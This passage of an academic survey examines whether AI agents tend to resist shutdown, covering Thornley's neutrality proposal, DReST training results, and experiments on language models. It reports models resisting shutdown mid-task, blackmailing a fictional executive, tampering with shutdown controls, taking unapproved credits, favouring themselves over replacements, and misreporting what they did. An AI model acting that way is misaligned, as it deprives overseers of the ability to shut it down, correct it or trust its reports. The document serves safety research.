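Thornley defines preferences by behaviour, so an agent with no preference between two options picks one at random. He argues that his agent still wouldn't resist shutdown half the time, because a competent agent never gives any length of time before shutdown a probability of zero. If it did, it could never learn that it was wrong. In practice, it chooses between lotteries that include all the same lengths with different probabilities.

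Thornley then argues that an agent with no preference between lengths of time before shutdown won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. Similarly, a customer spinning a wheel for a free ice cream won't pay the seller to bias the spin if they have no preference among the flavours. Thornley calls this property Neutrality. A neutral agent chooses one lottery over another if the first does better for at least one length and no worse for any other.

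In his main example, an agent that wants only paperclips can allow shutdown or give up one paperclip to make early shutdown less likely:

| Option | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An expected utility maximizer resists shutdown, but a neutral agent allows it because it compares the options one column at a time and finds that allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip in each column. The neutral agent's goal hasn't changed, and its beliefs about the button are accurate.

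The argument requires resisting shutdown to have some drawback for the agent. Thornley thinks it nearly always does, because the agent can't use the same time and energy to make paperclips. He discusses several exceptions, such as an agent that builds its factory on top of the only shutdown button because that happens to be the best site. People can reduce this risk by having several independent ways to shut the agent down.

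A harder case is an agent that would take surviving after resisting as evidence that it is powerful. Suppose it would expect 10 paperclips from a late shutdown if it had resisted, and 3 if it had not. Resisting is now worse if shutdown comes early but better if it comes late, so Neutrality doesn't rule it out. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting and would probably fail.

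The design weakens only one part of the survival drive. Thornley defines shutdown as the arrival of a particular signal, so a neutral robot will still wait for traffic to pass before crossing a road. Resources are also still useful to it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as part of a game in which the robot assists a human, combining incomplete preferences with the uncertainty of the off-switch game.

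### Training for neutrality

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) introduced a reward function called DReST in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* to train agents with these preferences. The agent plays the same small game many times in a row. Each time, its reward depends on how close it came to the best possible score for the length it chose, and shrinks the more often it has chosen that length before. If each repetition multiplies the reward by 0.9 and the agent has already played three long games and one short one, another long game earns only 81% as much as an equally good short one. The agent therefore does best by mixing the two lengths.

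Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, used this reward to train neural networks that move around a grid and collect coins, where pressing a button delays shutdown. They measured two things:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(*L* = *l*) · log₂ Pr(*L* = *l*)

Usefulness = Σ Pr(*L* = *l*) · (expected score at length *l*) / (best possible expected score at length *l*)

where *L* is the length of the game and the sums run over the available lengths. With two lengths, Neutrality is 1 for an agent that chooses each half the time and 0 for one that always chooses the same length. (This score measures random choice between lengths, whereas the property in Thornley's argument concerns lotteries.)

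The following results, measured after 100 million steps, are for grids the agents hadn't seen in training. PPO and A2C are two standard learning algorithms.

| Training | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

On new grids, the DReST agents were 11% and 17% more useful than the ordinary agents, although the ordinary agents did better on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that acting at random kept the DReST agents from memorizing the training grids too closely.

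They also fine-tuned four language models on written choices between shutdown times and qualities of work. In October 2026 they found that the order of the options had partly caused their first results, and reran the experiments with the order randomized. In the updated *Towards shutdownable agents*, the DReST models score between 0.65 and 0.88 on Neutrality, compared with at most 0.06 for models fine-tuned with an ordinary reward. All of them score at least 0.99 on Usefulness.

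Another test measures resistance to shutdown more directly. In one prompt, a model has a 65% chance of being shut down early, with a legal summary that scores 3, and a 35% chance of being shut down late, with one that scores 9. It can spend time writing a script that cuts the chance of early shutdown to 25% but lowers the scores to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent would refuse to write it. The table gives the percentage of answers in which the model accepted lower scores to influence shutdown, both on this test and on a second one where doing so raised the expected score less.

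| Model | Main test: ordinary reward | Main test: DReST | Low-gain test: ordinary reward | Low-gain test: DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

The training moved every model closer to neutral about shutdown, on a kind of choice that the training hadn't included. Added randomness doesn't fully explain the change, because it would pull the percentages toward 50, and two of them fell below 50 on the low-gain test. The models also still chose sensibly on most control questions. But a fully neutral model would score 0 on every test, and on the main test all four models still paid to influence shutdown in about two-thirds or more of their answers.

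The models also only chose between written options, without doing any of the work. *ShutdownMod* (2026) turns records of agents' actions into shutdown evaluations, to make the tests more realistic. Experiments on whether language models resist shutdown during a task are a separate body of evidence.

### Very short-sighted agents

A simpler way to weaken the survival drive is to make an agent care less about future reward, like the robot in the hall that switched itself off rather than give up a reward of 3. If staying on earns a robot a reward of 1 at every later step, the most it will give up to avoid shutdown is γ/(1 − γ), where γ is its discount factor. This limit is 1 at γ = 0.5 and about 0.1 at γ = 0.09, so even a short-sighted robot will resist shutdown if it loses little enough reward by resisting. The limit is zero only at γ = 0.

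Some theorems about shutdown don't apply to agents designed to accept it by giving little weight to later rewards. Krakovna and Kramar's result needs a discount factor, γ, high enough for later rewards to outweigh a single reward for shutting down. As Thorstad notes, Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense only for γ near 1.

Short-sightedness makes an agent less useful. Thornley describes an agent that can add $1 to its user's account now or $3 at the next step, with a 1% chance of shutdown in between. A discounting agent takes the $1 if γ is below about 0.34. Neutrality alone doesn't determine the choice, because taking the $1 is better if shutdown comes early and waiting is better if it comes late. Thornley therefore adds conditions under which the agent maximizes the sum of its utilities across the possible trajectory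 lengths, ignoring how its choice affects their probabilities. Taking the $1 scores 1 + 1 = 2 and waiting scores 0 + 3 = 3, so his agent waits.

Such an agent can plan for the future while ignoring its own influence on how long it will run. It behaves like a person who saves for next year but sees no point in hiring a bodyguard, because she is certain that nothing she does can change her chance of dying at any given time.

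### The cost of neutrality

That person might also live recklessly, which is the basis of Thorstad's other objection. He compares neutral agents to a tax-dodger who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off if he hasn't paid. The tax-dodger overlooks that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, an agent that treats the length of its life as fixed overlooks the good it could do by staying on.

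In Thorstad's example, a grid like those in Cullen and colleagues' experiments, an agent can reach one coin in a short game and 100 in a long one. An agent that picks each length half the time and collects every coin it can reach gets perfect scores for both Neutrality and Usefulness, but it averages only 50.5 coins. An ordinary agent presses the button for the long game and collects 100. The difference grows without limit as coins are added to the long game, though with two lengths the first agent always averages at least half as many coins as the ordinary one. *Towards shutdownable agents* acknowledges that expected score would be closer to what people normally mean by usefulness, and leaves tests of that to later work.

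Thornley's paper first appeared before Thorstad's, but it contains a reply to the charge of bad reasoning. He considers a driver who can pay $10 to protect a parked car from vandals. She will wish she had kept the money whether or not the windscreen ends up broken, but she should still pay, because paying makes a broken windscreen less likely. Thornley points out that keeping the money is a mistake only for someone who prefers an intact windscreen and $10 less to a broken one. His agent has no such preference between a long history and a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards.

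That defends the agent's rationality, but its user may still want the longer history. In one of Thornley's own examples, an agent can earn its user $1 honestly, with a 1% chance of shutdown at the next step, or steal $2, with a 99% chance. If it is still running after that, it earns another $100. Honest work is worth about $100 to the user on average and theft about $3, but a neutral agent steals, because theft brings in one more dollar whether shutdown comes early or late. Even a very short-sighted agent would do better, since it would choose honest work at any discount factor γ above about 0.01.

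Thornley accepts this drawback but answers that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to count theft as a loss. They can repeat this for each bad choice they discover, since the agent won't resist. This answer is reasonable for small thefts but poor for harm that can't be undone.

The example also shows that an ordinary agent may stay honest to avoid shutdown, as some taxpayers do to avoid jail. But the same motive gives a dishonest agent a reason to hide what it has done. A neutral agent won't give up anything to avoid early shutdown, so if hiding the theft takes any extra effort, it will steal openly, which gives its owner a better chance of catching it.

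## Language-model agents

Developers build today's most capable AI agents on language models, and none of the formal models above describes these agents closely. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Its developers then train it to follow instructions and solve problems. A program turns the model into an agent by giving it an instruction, running the commands it writes, returning the results and prompting it to continue.

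Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, a language-model agent gets its goals from several places. The company that deploys it writes standing instructions, a user adds a request, and training leaves habits and preferences that nobody can fully list. Nobody gave it a utility function or a discount rate. It chooses by generating text, which may or may not involve comparing options.

No theorem shows that this architecture produces a convergent drive. If the prompt is treated as the target, Turner and Tadepalli's theorem applies only if rearranging the prompts rearranges the agent's choices in a regular way. Changing the prompt does change what the agent does, but nobody has shown that regularity for language models, and the prompts people write are far from an even sample of the possible ones. As Turner points out in discussing AI psychology, what such an agent does depends on how it selects among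 plans, so researchers have had to study its behavior by experiment.

### Four explanations for the same act

If an agent disables the script that would have shut it down, at least four explanations are possible, and each suggests a different follow-up test.

| Explanation | Why the agent disabled the script | A comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Means-end reasoning | It worked out that staying on would serve its goal | Make staying on useless for the goal |
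| Ambiguous instructions | Two instructions conflicted and it guessed wrong about which came first | State which one comes first |
| Imitation | It continued the text the way stories about AI usually go | Change the names and the drama but keep the incentives |
| Over-persistence | Training rewarded finished tasks, so it treats whatever is in the way as an obstacle | Tell it that another system will finish the task equally well |

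Means-end reasoning and over-persistence are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because both lead an agent to resist when shutdown would interrupt its work. Their effects can differ when somebody else can do the work. A means-end reasoner then has no reason to resist, but an agent with a habit of finishing what it started may still resist. The explanations can also combine. For example, a model might imitate a fictional AI that reasons about means and ends.

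### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), whose study Thorstad calls the most comprehensive so far, gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, which each model fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the model received a message warning that the next use of the command would start a script that switched it off. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

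Clearer instructions reduced shutdown resistance, though unevenly. When instructed to comply with shutdown, GPT-5 resisted in 0% of runs, o3 in 2%, and Grok 4 in 72%. Grok 4's rate was still 67% with the added instruction to comply even if doing so interfered with its task. The rate fell to 2% only with an instruction that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction."

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything other than immediately running the command as non-compliance. With no instruction about shutdown, the model complied in only 7% of 1,000 runs. Its written reasoning showed uncertainty about which instruction took precedence, and sometimes raised the possibility that the warning was part of the puzzle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda then added an instruction that shutdown took precedence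 and that the model should comply by running the command as usual. With this instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini complied in every run, even when the prompt added that a newer model would replace them.

In another version, the shutdown request came after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied in every run. A model that valued survival for its own sake would have had as much reason to resist after submitting its answers as before.

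However, these results do not rule out means-end reasoning. Once an agent has submitted its answers, staying on no longer helps with the task, so Omohundro's robot would also comply with the shutdown order. And a clear order can change what an agent does even if the agent understands, as did the chess robot that lost 300 points for resisting its operator, that shutdown will stop it from finishing.

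Both teams think the models resisted mainly to complete their task, and the debate since has been about how much that matters. Some people distinguish two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model protects itself because shutdown would interrupt the task in its prompt. In the general kind, training has made it inclined to protect itself whatever the task. They worry less about the narrow kind because a sentence in the prompt can override it. Others reply that the thesis only ever required the narrow kind, since an agent that keeps getting new goals, and concludes each time that it has to stay on, will behave much like one with a lasting drive to survive.

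That reply seems right about the thesis, but the sentence in the prompt may still not be enough protection. With Grok 4, it took three attempts to find one that nearly worked. Thorstad notes that most of the remaining problem came from Grok 4, one of thirteen models, and that none of the models could do significant harm by carrying on.

### When the approved route is closed

Varying how useful a forbidden act is can distinguish a confused agent from a calculating one better than clarifying an order can, because a calculating agent may also care about orders. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) describes seven computing tasks of the kind an office might give an agent, each with an official way to finish and a shortcut that the rules normally forbid. In one, a team's budget is about to run out, which will slow down its cloud services. The agent can scale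 the services down and request more money, or take credits from another team without approval. In others, the shortcut is to tamper with the controls that will shut down a training run or a virtual machine.

Ten models attempted each task in eight versions, three times per version. They took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Each version had 210 runs:

| Version | Runs with the shortcut | Rate |
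|---|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
| Baseline, with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| Rules about the shortcut left vague | 14 | 6.7% |
| Success described as critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Success described as critical, with existential stakes | 3 | 1.4% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

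The cleanest comparison is between the two versions that permitted the shortcut. Agents took it 17 times in the version where it helped and once in the version where it didn't. Means-end reasoning predicts this difference, and confusion about the rules can't explain it because both versions had the same rules. Vagueness separately raised the count from 4 to 14. Higher stakes had no effect, although a model acting out a story about a desperate AI might be expected to respond to them.

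Blocking the official route had the largest effect, and over-persistence is a serious possible explanation. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the records of all 86 cases and confirmed that in 83 the agent took a shortcut aimed at completing the task. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the policy or another document that set the limit.

They also reran the blocked version with two Gemini models on the three tasks where shortcuts were most common. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, but in only 4 of 18 when they had an approved way to report that they were stuck. Reporting doesn't advance the goal, so a pure means-end reasoner should have ignored that option, while an agent that mainly needs some acceptable way to end the task would use it. But a simple reminder of the policy also reduced the count to 4, so this small follow-up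 can't establish which kind of agent the models are.

Most agents kept to the rules even when the official route was blocked. In the budget task, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and took them from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and left the task unfinished. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases of rule-breaking, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none. The shortcut would have helped all ten models equally, so the results measure, in working systems, Thorstad's gap between Goal Realization (a means would help an agent achieve its goal) and Goal Pursuit (the agent pursues that means).

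The tasks were short and had no outside consequences. Only 11 transcripts contain a clear remark about being in a test, but models may detect a test more often than the transcripts show. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also point out that some of the shortcuts in their study are ordinary rule-breaking, which is not on the usual lists of convergent drives.

### Blackmail, and stories about AI

In a better-known experiment, recounted in Chin's *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models access to the email of a fictional company. The messages revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down later that day. Several models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the shutdown. Across the scenarios, most of the models resorted to blackmail, corporate spying or something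 similar when Lynch and colleagues removed the less harmful options. A direct order not to blackmail or leak information made this less common but didn't stop it.

The written reasoning in such runs can closely resemble Omohundro's argument for self-preservation. In one run, a model with the goal of serving American interests wrote that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so" and then planned the blackmail. But the reasons a model writes down may not be what caused it to act.

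In one variant, Lynch and colleagues gave the models no explicit goal and told them that the replacement system shared their priorities. By the usual argument for instrumental convergence, the models then had little reason to preserve themselves, but most still blackmailed the executive. Some distrusted the claim about the successor, as a careful means-end reasoner might, while others asserted that self-preservation was critical.

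Researchers at Anthropic now think imitation explains much of this behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations and included very little tool use. They think the model therefore treated the email scenario as the start of a dramatic story and reverted to acting like the AI systems in the fiction it had learned from.

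They offer two pieces of evidence. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The blackmail rate also fell from 65% to 19% after training on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, mixed with invented stories about well-behaved AI. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

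The test with names is the more informative of the two. An agent would lose the same things in a shutdown whatever its name, so means-end reasoning alone can't explain the effect. The misbehaviour remained fairly common under the name Claude, though. The training result shows that stories can reduce blackmail, but not where the blackmail came from, because stories also teach a model to care about other things, and that could reduce blackmail whatever its source.

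Kutasov and colleagues think it unlikely that reinforcement training caused the problem, partly because misbehaviour kept falling as this training continued. But the exercises in that experiment were meant to make the model harmless, so they are a poor test of whether rewarding success at coding or maths makes a model override people who get in its way.

Chin reports that Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when its reasoning treated the scenario as real than when it suspected a test. This is some evidence against the idea that the models were playing a part, since a model that thought it was in a story should, if anything, have been more willing to act as the villain. But a model may also behave better because it suspects a test. An experimenter could separate imitation from means-end reasoning by running the email scenario with and without the dramatic details, and with and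 without a goal that shutdown would frustrate. Removing the dramatic details should have the larger effect if the models are imitating, and removing the goal should if they are reasoning from means to ends.

Some models also protect other models from shutdown. University of California researchers who found this suggested that the models may be following patterns in human data, such as people's instinct to protect loved ones and even strangers (Fortune, 2026). Saving another system seldom helps an agent with its own task, so imitation of people explains this behavior better than means-end reasoning does.

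Training can remove the behaviour from these tests, whatever its cause. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI declined to misbehave in similar situations, and its average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the choice in terms of ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces a moral dilemma. Claude Opus 4.5's rate was 0%. Staying on would still have helped these models pursue the goals in their prompts, so the training seems to have worked by giving them other considerations to weigh against staying on.

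### A model that judges its own replacement

Asking a model whether it wants to survive reveals little, because training teaches models to say no. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) looked for inconsistent judgments instead. They generated 1,000 scenarios in which a company must decide whether to replace one AI system with another that scores up to five percentage points better on average. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as the candidate replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model recommends against the replacement in the first role and for it in the second.

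Thirteen of the 23 models scored above 40%. A version of Grok 4 scored highest, at 77.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lowest, at 3.5%. The bias was strongest when the candidate was only slightly better than the old system. A model in the role of the old system would cite switching costs and proven reliability, but would dismiss the same costs as negligible when it was the candidate.

A model that chose at random would score 25%, so some of the lower scores aren't far from chance. But random choices would produce the opposite reversal just as often, with the model arguing against itself in both roles, and Migliarini and colleagues found that extremely rare.

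Means-end reasoning is a weak explanation for these results. The prompts consist mainly of a role, two sets of scores and a request for a decision, so they give the model little to achieve by staying in service. More reasoning also reduced the bias. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 69.8% on low reasoning and 37.9% on high, and Qwen3-8B scored 85.6% with its thinking mode off and 41.6% with it on. If means-end reasoning had caused the bias, more reasoning should not have reduced it so much, unless it also helped the models recognize the test. Telling the thinking version of Qwen3-30B that it was being evaluated did lower its score, from 33.2% to 19.7%.

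A model cast as a product may simply argue for that product, as a salesperson would. Migliarini and colleagues partly address this by also asking the models to judge each pair as outsiders. These verdicts matched the ones the models gave as the candidate better than the ones they gave as the system in use, so most of the distortion came from the role that faced replacement. For small improvements, however, the models often preferred to keep the old system even as outsiders. A more direct test would have the model speak for the *company* that sells the old system. If it reversed its verdict just as often, the benchmark would mainly be measuring advocacy rather than a response to the threat of shutdown.

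Instructions mattered here too. When the prompt told the model to accept replacement, the score fell from 76.6% to 32.1% for the ordinary version of Qwen3-30B and from 33.2% to 3.2% for the thinking version. Describing the candidate replacement as a fine-tuned version of the old system halved the thinking version's score. This resembles Bostrom's remark that software able to copy itself may care little about any one machine, though a model could pick up that attitude from human writing rather than reach it by reasoning.

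A low score doesn't guarantee good judgment. When Migliarini and colleagues used real models and those models' published results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly any rival in at least half of the trials, even by some rivals with worse published results.

### The effect of reinforcement training

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, so over-persistence and means-end reasoning are both reasons to expect trouble from it. He et al. (2025) set out to compare reinforcement-trained models with others on InstrumentalEval, a benchmark of 76 scenarios. The scenarios cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deceiving people. The tested model writes an answer to each scenario, and a second model judges whether the answer shows such behaviour.

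In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used the same scenarios to test a single model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, before, during and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as maths and code. They could do this because the model's developers had published copies from many stages of its training.

| Stage of training | Answers judged instrumental |
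|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on preferred answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The rate had already risen before reinforcement learning began, and it ended at less than half its starting value. The rate for a larger version of the model also fell, from 35.5% after the first stage to 22.4% at the end. Testing only the copy from step 200 would have led to the opposite conclusion.

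The decline is less certain than it looks in the table. Alparslan and colleagues had a second judge score the same answers, and the two judges agreed on only 69% of them on average and 55% at the peak. They also cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words). Reasoning models often write more as reinforcement learning goes on, so some answers from late in training may have been cut off before reaching anything a judge could object to. Solving maths problems also rarely rewards a model for staying switched on or gathering resources. Long tasks in which an agent has to get past obstacles would be a harder test.

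*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) uses the same 76 scenarios but adds one of two short passages to each prompt. One stresses completing the objective without interruption and keeping control of resources. The other requires transparency and forbids deception and resistance to shutdown. The table gives the percentage of answers judged instrumental for three versions of Qwen3-30B.

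| Version | First addition | Second addition |
|---|---|---|
| Base (has only learned to predict text) | 60.0 | 25.4 |
| Instruct (trained to follow instructions) | 81.7 | 2.8 |
| Thinking (trained for long reasoning) | 73.2 | 4.2 |

The base version has had no reinforcement training, so whatever it writes about evading shutdown comes from the text it learned to predict. This is good evidence that imitation alone can produce such answers when a prompt invites them. The gap between the columns is also far larger than any gap between the two trained versions, and in the smaller 4B models the thinking version scored higher than the instruct version under both additions. How reinforcement-trained models compare with others therefore depends heavily on how the prompts are worded. InstrumentalEval also collects only written answers, and a model that describes how to evade shutdown might not actually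 do it.

### Are language agents safer?

*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) argues that agents built around language models are much easier to align than agents trained from scratch by reward. The agents it describes are programs that store their beliefs, goals and plans as English sentences and use a language model to reason about them. In the simulated town of Smallville, for example, a character called Sam Moore woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking his neighbours for their votes.

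The case for language-model agents rests on three advantages. Developers can state a goal in words and rely on the model's common sense to interpret it, instead of having to find a formula that captures what they meant. The agent can also tell means from ends. Unlike the game-playing agent that hoarded keys, it can recognize that keys are for opening chests. Finally, people or other AI systems can read the agent's plans and stop the dangerous ones.

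To show how much this might matter, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from Joe Carlsmith's estimate that advanced AI has about a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by escaping human control. If language agents make two of Carlsmith's steps ten times less likely and a third half as likely, the chance falls to about 0.05%. With more modest reductions, it falls to 1.9%. These figures only illustrate the argument. Thorstad relies on the same argument when he says that language models are less prone to exploit badly stated goals.

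The second advantage addresses one route to convergent drives, in which training turns a useful means into something the agent wants for its own sake, but it doesn't address the original route. Omohundro's robot protects itself because it understands that staying on is a means to its goal, and an agent that is better at telling means from ends should also be better at recognizing this. The Gemini agents showed the skill that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe when they took a shortcut because it was useful, and not otherwise.

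The experiments support the first advantage up to a point. Adding a sentence to the prompt usually changed what the models did, and sometimes stopped something they had done nearly every time. Developers can also train limits into a model, as Cullen and colleagues did by training agents to be neutral about how long they run. But some clear instructions failed. Grok 4 kept working after an instruction to allow shutdown, and some models blackmailed an executive after an instruction not to. Hoscilowicz adds that a model that is easy for its owner to steer is also easy to steer for anyone else who can write its prompt or, if its weights are public, retrain it.

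Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered whether the underlying model might have goals of its own and work them into the readable plans it writes. They thought this unlikely because the model was not told that its output controls an agent. But agents now get instructions that list their tools and their job, and in *Instrumental Choices* one Gemini agent wrote that it would fail an alignment test if it broke the policy.

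The agents in that study also misreported their work. One called an unauthorized transfer "finance-approved", and another modified the shutdown controls and then reported that it had avoided bypassing them. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't claim that these statements were deliberate lies. They detected the shortcuts by checking the files and accounts that the agents had changed. A supervisor who read only the final reports would have missed the shortcuts.

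In an online discussion of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's proposal, a reader objected that language agents seemed too slow to compete. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had already acknowledged that these agents might do worse at tasks that require practice, and that developers would then have an incentive to put more money into reinforcement learning. Developers have since invested in reinforcement learning for the language models themselves. Much of the argument depended on a separation between a readable planner and a reward-trained network, and that separation has largely disappeared.

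## Which conclusions survive a change of agent

Weisberg's procedure begins with a search for results that several models share. Here the models are the seven kinds of agent described so far, and the candidate results are six drives. The marks in the table have these meanings:

- **Proved:** the drive follows from the assumptions that define the column.
- **Conditional:** the drive follows only with a further condition.
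- **Fails:** there is an example of such an agent without the drive, and no theorem in the drive's favour.
- **Observed:** experimenters have seen behaviour that would serve the drive, whatever caused it.
- **A dash:** none of the work described above gives a result.

| Drive | Expected utility, random goal | Optimal policy in an MDP | Agents with neighbours | Trained or imperfect | Universal learner | Designed to accept shutdown | Language model |
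|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping options open | Proved | Conditional | – | Conditional | – | – | – |
| Survival | Conditional | Conditional | – | Conditional | Conditional | Fails | Observed |
| Goal preservation | Conditional | – | – | – | Conditional | – | – |
| Information | Conditional | – | – | – | Fails | Conditional | – |
| Resources | Conditional | – | Conditional | – | – | – | Observed |
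| Disempowering others | Fails | – | Conditional | – | – | – | Observed |

More than half of the 42 cells are empty, and only one is marked "proved" without a further condition. Some cells are empty because the question doesn't apply to the model. For example, an agent with a perfect map has nothing to learn, and an agent with unlimited computing power has no use for another processor.

### What reverses each drive

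The conclusion that agents tend to keep their options open has the best support. Tarsney proved it for choices where one branch offers everything the other does and more. Turner and colleagues' theorems also cover choices where one act leaves available a relabelled copy of the other act's options, rather than the same options. The tendency can disappear if the agent's goal concerns its own commands, as happened with Turner's pixel-flipping agent.

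Whether an agent seeks to survive depends heavily on where zero lies on the reward scale. AIXI seeks death if its rewards are all negative, and Krakovna and Kramar's theorem about trained agents fails once rewards can be negative. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the position of zero makes no difference. These results differ because the modellers represent death differently. A trained network may have nothing inside it that corresponds to a zero.

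Whether an agent seeks to survive also depends on what follows a shutdown. Tarsney's argument holds only if an agent that keeps running could bring about whatever would happen after its destruction. In Thorstad's Dreamland, shutdown leads to many harmless states, which reverses the prediction that the agent will avoid it. The column for agents designed to accept shutdown is marked "fails" because a neutral agent won't sacrifice anything to run for longer, and a robot that wants what its operator wants can have a reason to defer to her. In practice, Cullen and colleagues' training weakened language models' drive to survive but did not eliminate it.

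Whether an agent preserves its goal depends on how it judges the future. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent judges the future by its present goal and so keeps that goal, while their hedonistic agent gives it up for one that is easier to satisfy. The theorems about Markov decision processes don't cover goal preservation, because the agent cannot change its reward function. For language models, InstrumentalEval includes scenarios about pretending to be aligned, which could protect a goal from retraining, but the rates given above combine these scenarios with hacking and other behaviour.

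A theorem shows that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that can use it, whatever the agent wants. If gathering information takes resources, however, whether it is worth gathering depends on the agent's goal. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker would rather fake its observations than learn about the world. In the off-switch game, the drive for information conflicts with the drive for survival, because the robot leaves its switch alone to learn from the human's decision.

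The condition in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem on resources fails when a neighbour can defend itself well or when the goal is easy to satisfy. The resources mark for language models is based on cases such as the agent that took another team's cloud credits.

The claim that agents will tend to disempower others has little theoretical support, although it is the claimed drive that matters most to arguments about catastrophe. In Tarsney's pizza example, several people have absolute power at once, and Stavrianos found that total power is fixed only when players are directly opposed and in equilibrium. An argument that agents will disempower others therefore needs a premise about how far their goals conflict. The language models that blackmailed a fictional executive were trying to control one of that person's decisions, which is much narrower than disempowering humanity.

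### What the proofs have in common

Most of the proofs in the first two rows reach the shared result by assuming two things, one about the agent's surroundings and one about its goals. The options after one act must contain a copy of the options after another, and a goal must be as likely as any version of it that swaps the values of outcomes. A proof can then pair each goal with a swapped version. Krakovna and Kramar use a variant in which a room gives its reward more often than Off does.

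The strongest robust theorem that these results support is roughly this:

Suppose the options after act X include *n* separate copies of the options after act Y. Suppose also that the agent's choice depends only on how its goal scores the options, and that swapping a goal's scores between options gives an equally likely goal. Then, other things equal, goals that make the agent more likely to choose X are at least *n* times as probable as goals that make it more likely to choose Y.

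Suppose a robot can either press a switch that turns it off or take a corridor that leads to five rooms, and it cares only about where it ends up. The odds that its goal favours the corridor are then at least five to one.

This theorem has parameter robustness, in the terms Weisberg and Reisman used for the Volterra principle, because it holds at every discount rate as long as the copies are exact. It also has a good deal of structural robustness. Turner and Tadepalli showed that the result holds whether agents choose the best outcome, the worst outcome or a partly random one. It mostly lacks representational robustness, because the results about AIXI and agents that rewrite themselves use different arguments.

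A random goal tends to favour the act with more options, and this conclusion holds across agents. Whether that act keeps the agent running depends on its environment. The theorem does not refer to survival or resources, and we can derive survival from it only by assuming that staying on leaves copies of whatever shutdown leads to. Dreamland breaks this condition, and there the same theorem implies that a random goal tends to favour pressing the switch.

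Other positive results have a simpler basis. AIXI with positive rewards, Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent and the agent that takes resources from other regions all score possible futures by one standard and choose the highest-scoring one. The proofs about these agents make no assumption about how common each goal is, but they apply only to agents whose goals and environments meet particular conditions.

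The third step in Weisberg's procedure gives an empirical meaning to the "if" part of a robust theorem, which he describes as a causal structure. In the Adriatic, that structure was fish eating other fish, and a biologist could look for it. An engineer could similarly list the states a robot can still reach after each act. The symmetry of goals is harder to interpret. If it expresses only an observer's ignorance, it does not cause anything the robot does. If it describes how training distributes goals, it is a factual claim, and the CoinRun agent that kept running to the end of the level is evidence against it.

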